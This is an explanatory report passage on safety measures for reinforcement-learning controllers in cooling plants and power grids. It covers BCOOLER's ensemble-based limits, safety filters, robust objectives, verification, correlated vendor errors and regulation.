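Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) published more detailed evidence on a later, similar system, BCOOLER, in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it at a university and at a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. Reinforcement learning trains a controller from the rewards its actions bring, and here the reward was lower energy use. BCOOLER alternated days with the plant's usual rule-based controller, made by the building company Trane, which makes this a fairer comparison than Google's. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

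At each step, BCOOLER considers 100,000 combinations of settings. A group of neural networks, trained on the same data from different starting points, predicts the energy use and 24 other quantities that have limits, such as temperatures. For each quantity with a limit, BCOOLER takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the networks' predictions, and rejects the combination if μ + ασ exceeds the limit. For example, if the chilled water limit is 7°C and the predictions have a mean of 6.8°C and a standard deviation of 0.15°C, the combination passes this check when α is 1 and fails when α is 2.

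This resembles a tightened limit in tube-based control, but σ measures only how much the networks disagree. If the data contain no heat wave, all the networks may be wrong in the same direction during one. Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee that future measurements would stay within limits, so they designed BCOOLER to respect the limits "if the prediction model is correct" and adjusted it by hand when necessary. The building's own control system also checked each action. This design was reasonable because the buildings could tolerate small violations, but it would not be enough for a plant where one violation is dangerous.

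*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the evidence for BCOOLER comes from two field experiments, not a lasting, broad rollout. It also does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's. Whether Google's system is reinforcement learning makes little difference to safety, because both systems choose actions by predicted average energy use and rely on separate limits.

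*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists a few other real deployments. The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS and the Vector Institute, a research centre, developed a system to control cooling at TELUS network sites, where cooling uses about 40% of the energy. Siemens Energy and Dubai's electricity and water authority developed a gas-turbine controller in 2019 which, like the TELUS system, runs single plants rather than whole networks.

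Most of the work on whole grids is still in simulation. Since 2019, the French transmission operator RTE has run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which agents reconfigure substations and adjust generators on a simulated grid. A run ends early if the grid collapses. In one 2020 track, an opponent disconnected lines at unpredictable times. A high score in that track shows that an agent copes with that opponent's attacks, which is much weaker than a bound covering every attack of a given size.

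### AI in control rooms in 2026

Grid operators mostly use machine learning to advise people. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as decision support that gives the Texas grid operator's staff real-time recommendations. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (July 2026) reported that the US Department of Energy was funding AI tools for grid operations, including real-time support for operators.

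The most detailed official guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in six other countries. It covers AI in the systems that run physical equipment and advises caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It recommends that owners set safe operating bounds and thresholds for switching back to non-AI systems, and it states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The guidance is voluntary, and it notes that technical standards for AI still mostly address ordinary computer systems.

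A filter with a fallback controller fits this advice well. But CISA also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, which would make human control a less useful fallback. ISO New England's operators raised the same concern about automated tools in 2020.

Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports that New York's regulators launched an audit on 17 September 2026 of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI. Utilities will have to file reports twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, lists the uses as inspections, outage modelling and customer service, which are not direct control.

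Existing rules may also miss changes in the AI itself. The consultancy Ampyx Cyber, in *AI Change Management for Utilities*, points out that a vendor's update can change how a tool behaves without changing the configuration that utilities record under the North American grid security standard CIP-010. A filtered controller's safety guarantee would still hold after an update to the neural network alone, but not after an update to the filter or its model.

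### Changing the objective

The systems described so far put caution mainly in the limits and minimize average energy use within them. They could also make the objective itself robust, and for a system like BCOOLER this would take very little computing. Suppose five networks predict the energy use of two settings, in kilowatt-hours:

| Setting | Five predictions | Average | Worst weighted average | Highest |
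|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 91, 92, 93, 134 | 100 | 109.2 | 134 |
| B | 101, 102, 102, 103, 107 | 103 | 104.4 | 107 |

The fourth column shows a distributionally robust objective that can give any one network up to twice its equal share of the weight. B is the best action under both this objective and the plain worst case, but choosing it gives up 3% of average performance. The change adds almost no computation because the networks have already made the predictions. BCOOLER partly does this already. Except when it is exploring, it scores each action by the average plus α times the spread, and it would choose B with any α above about 0.2.

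Solving time is a bigger constraint for fast equipment. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, speed up an industrial filter with a learned approximation, but their formal guarantee covers only the exact version. A cooling plant that acts every five minutes usually has time for the exact calculation. Whole-grid scheduling is harder, as the work on robust dispatch showed.

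### Who chooses the set

A robust objective or filter protects only against the uncertainty in its set, and that set still has to be chosen when an AI system is in control. One approach is to learn the set from data. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) starts from a conservative disturbance set that is known to be large enough and fits a smaller one to the disturbances it observes. The smaller set improves performance but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) learns the plant's parameters during operation, with error bounds that hold for a finite amount of data, and uses a tube to cover the remaining uncertainty. For buildings, *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) measures the model's prediction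 errors and sets a separate margin for each step ahead.

These methods reduce conservatism more than they reduce the risk of rare events. BCOOLER gets about 10,000 records a month. If a dangerous condition never appears in 10,000 independent records, its probability at each step could be as high as 0.03%, with 95% confidence. At one step every five minutes, that would be about 30 times a year. Successive records from one building resemble each other, so they provide weaker evidence than independent records would.

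A designer can combine the two approaches by using physics to define the set for the hard limits and data to define the set for the objective. For example, the total rated power of the servers in a room is an upper bound on the heat they can produce, whatever the records contain. This bound doesn't account for a failed chiller, so the designer has to add that case by hand.

### What a machine-checked proof would cover

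AI may greatly reduce the effort needed to check the software. In formal verification, engineers prove that a program has a stated property, and a computer checks every step of the proof. Writing such a proof for a large program has traditionally taken experts years, but language models can now do some of this work. A safety filter is a good candidate for verification because it is small compared with the network whose actions it checks. A proof could establish that the filter never returns an action outside its computed limits, whatever the network outputs, and that it always finishes in time.

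The bound on w would be an assumption of the proof. In the server room, a verified filter with a bound of 0.2 fails when w is 0.5, just as the unverified one does. Verification removes programming errors, which do cause accidents, and makes the designer's assumptions easier to find because the proof has to include them.

### When the controller changes the odds

An ordinary ambiguity set assumes that the decision does not affect the uncertain quantities, but in infrastructure it often does. For example, a controller that lowers the price of charging electric cars at night changes the demand it was predicting.

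Qu, Jia and You (2025), in *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing*, give each decision its own ambiguity set. They estimate demand at an untried price from the records at nearby prices, and draw a Wasserstein ball around the estimate. The radius is the sum of a term that shrinks as records accumulate at each tried price and a term that grows with the product of the distance to the nearest tried price and how fast demand can change with price.

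Suppose a charging station has tried prices of 20, 30 and 40 cents, and each one-cent change in price can shift demand by at most two cars a day. Any price between these is at most 5 cents from the nearest tried one. If the station uses the records at that nearest price, the radius must include 10 cars a day, and the station can reduce that amount only by trying more prices, not by collecting more records at the same three.

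This answers the objection for prices. It helps less with grids, because the theorem requires demand to change smoothly with the decision, and grid demand can change abruptly, as it did when the Virginia data centres disconnected. Operators also cannot safely try settings near the point of failure.

### Many operators, one model

If many operators buy the same model, its errors no longer cancel out across them. A group of 100 buildings with demand errors of equal size needs ten times as much reserve when the error is shared as when the errors are independent.

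Filters can add to the problem. If 1,000 plants each save 0.2 megawatts under AI control and one faulty update causes their filters to switch them all back to their old rules, demand jumps by 200 megawatts. Each filter has worked correctly, but no single plant's model includes the combined jump. CISA also warns that tighter coupling between automated actions can cause cascading failures.

Grid operators could extend the n-1 rule to treat each vendor's model as a single component, so that the grid must be able to survive its sudden loss. Vendors could also stagger updates and fallbacks. Both measures require someone to know which plants use which model. Reports like New York's could supply that information for utilities, but not for private buildings.

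### Paid for the average

The hardest objection may be that a plant owner gains little from protecting others. Suppose a robust objective adds $30,000, or 3%, to an annual cooling bill of $1 million and lowers the annual chance of a serious failure by one percentage point. A failure would cost the owner $500,000 and everyone else $5 million. The owner's expected saving is only $5,000 a year, so the owner refuses. The expected saving for everyone, including the owner, is $55,000 a year, so the protection is worth buying.

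Rules and prices can change this calculation, but better algorithms do not. Grid companies follow the n-1 rule because they have to, and they pass the cost on to customers. A regulator could likewise require a filter with a published disturbance bound and let the owner minimize average cost within the filter's limits. This requirement is easier to enforce than a robust objective, because an inspector can compare the bound with recorded disturbances and count how often the filter intervened. To check a robust objective, the inspector would have to examine how the controller weights outcomes that have not happened.
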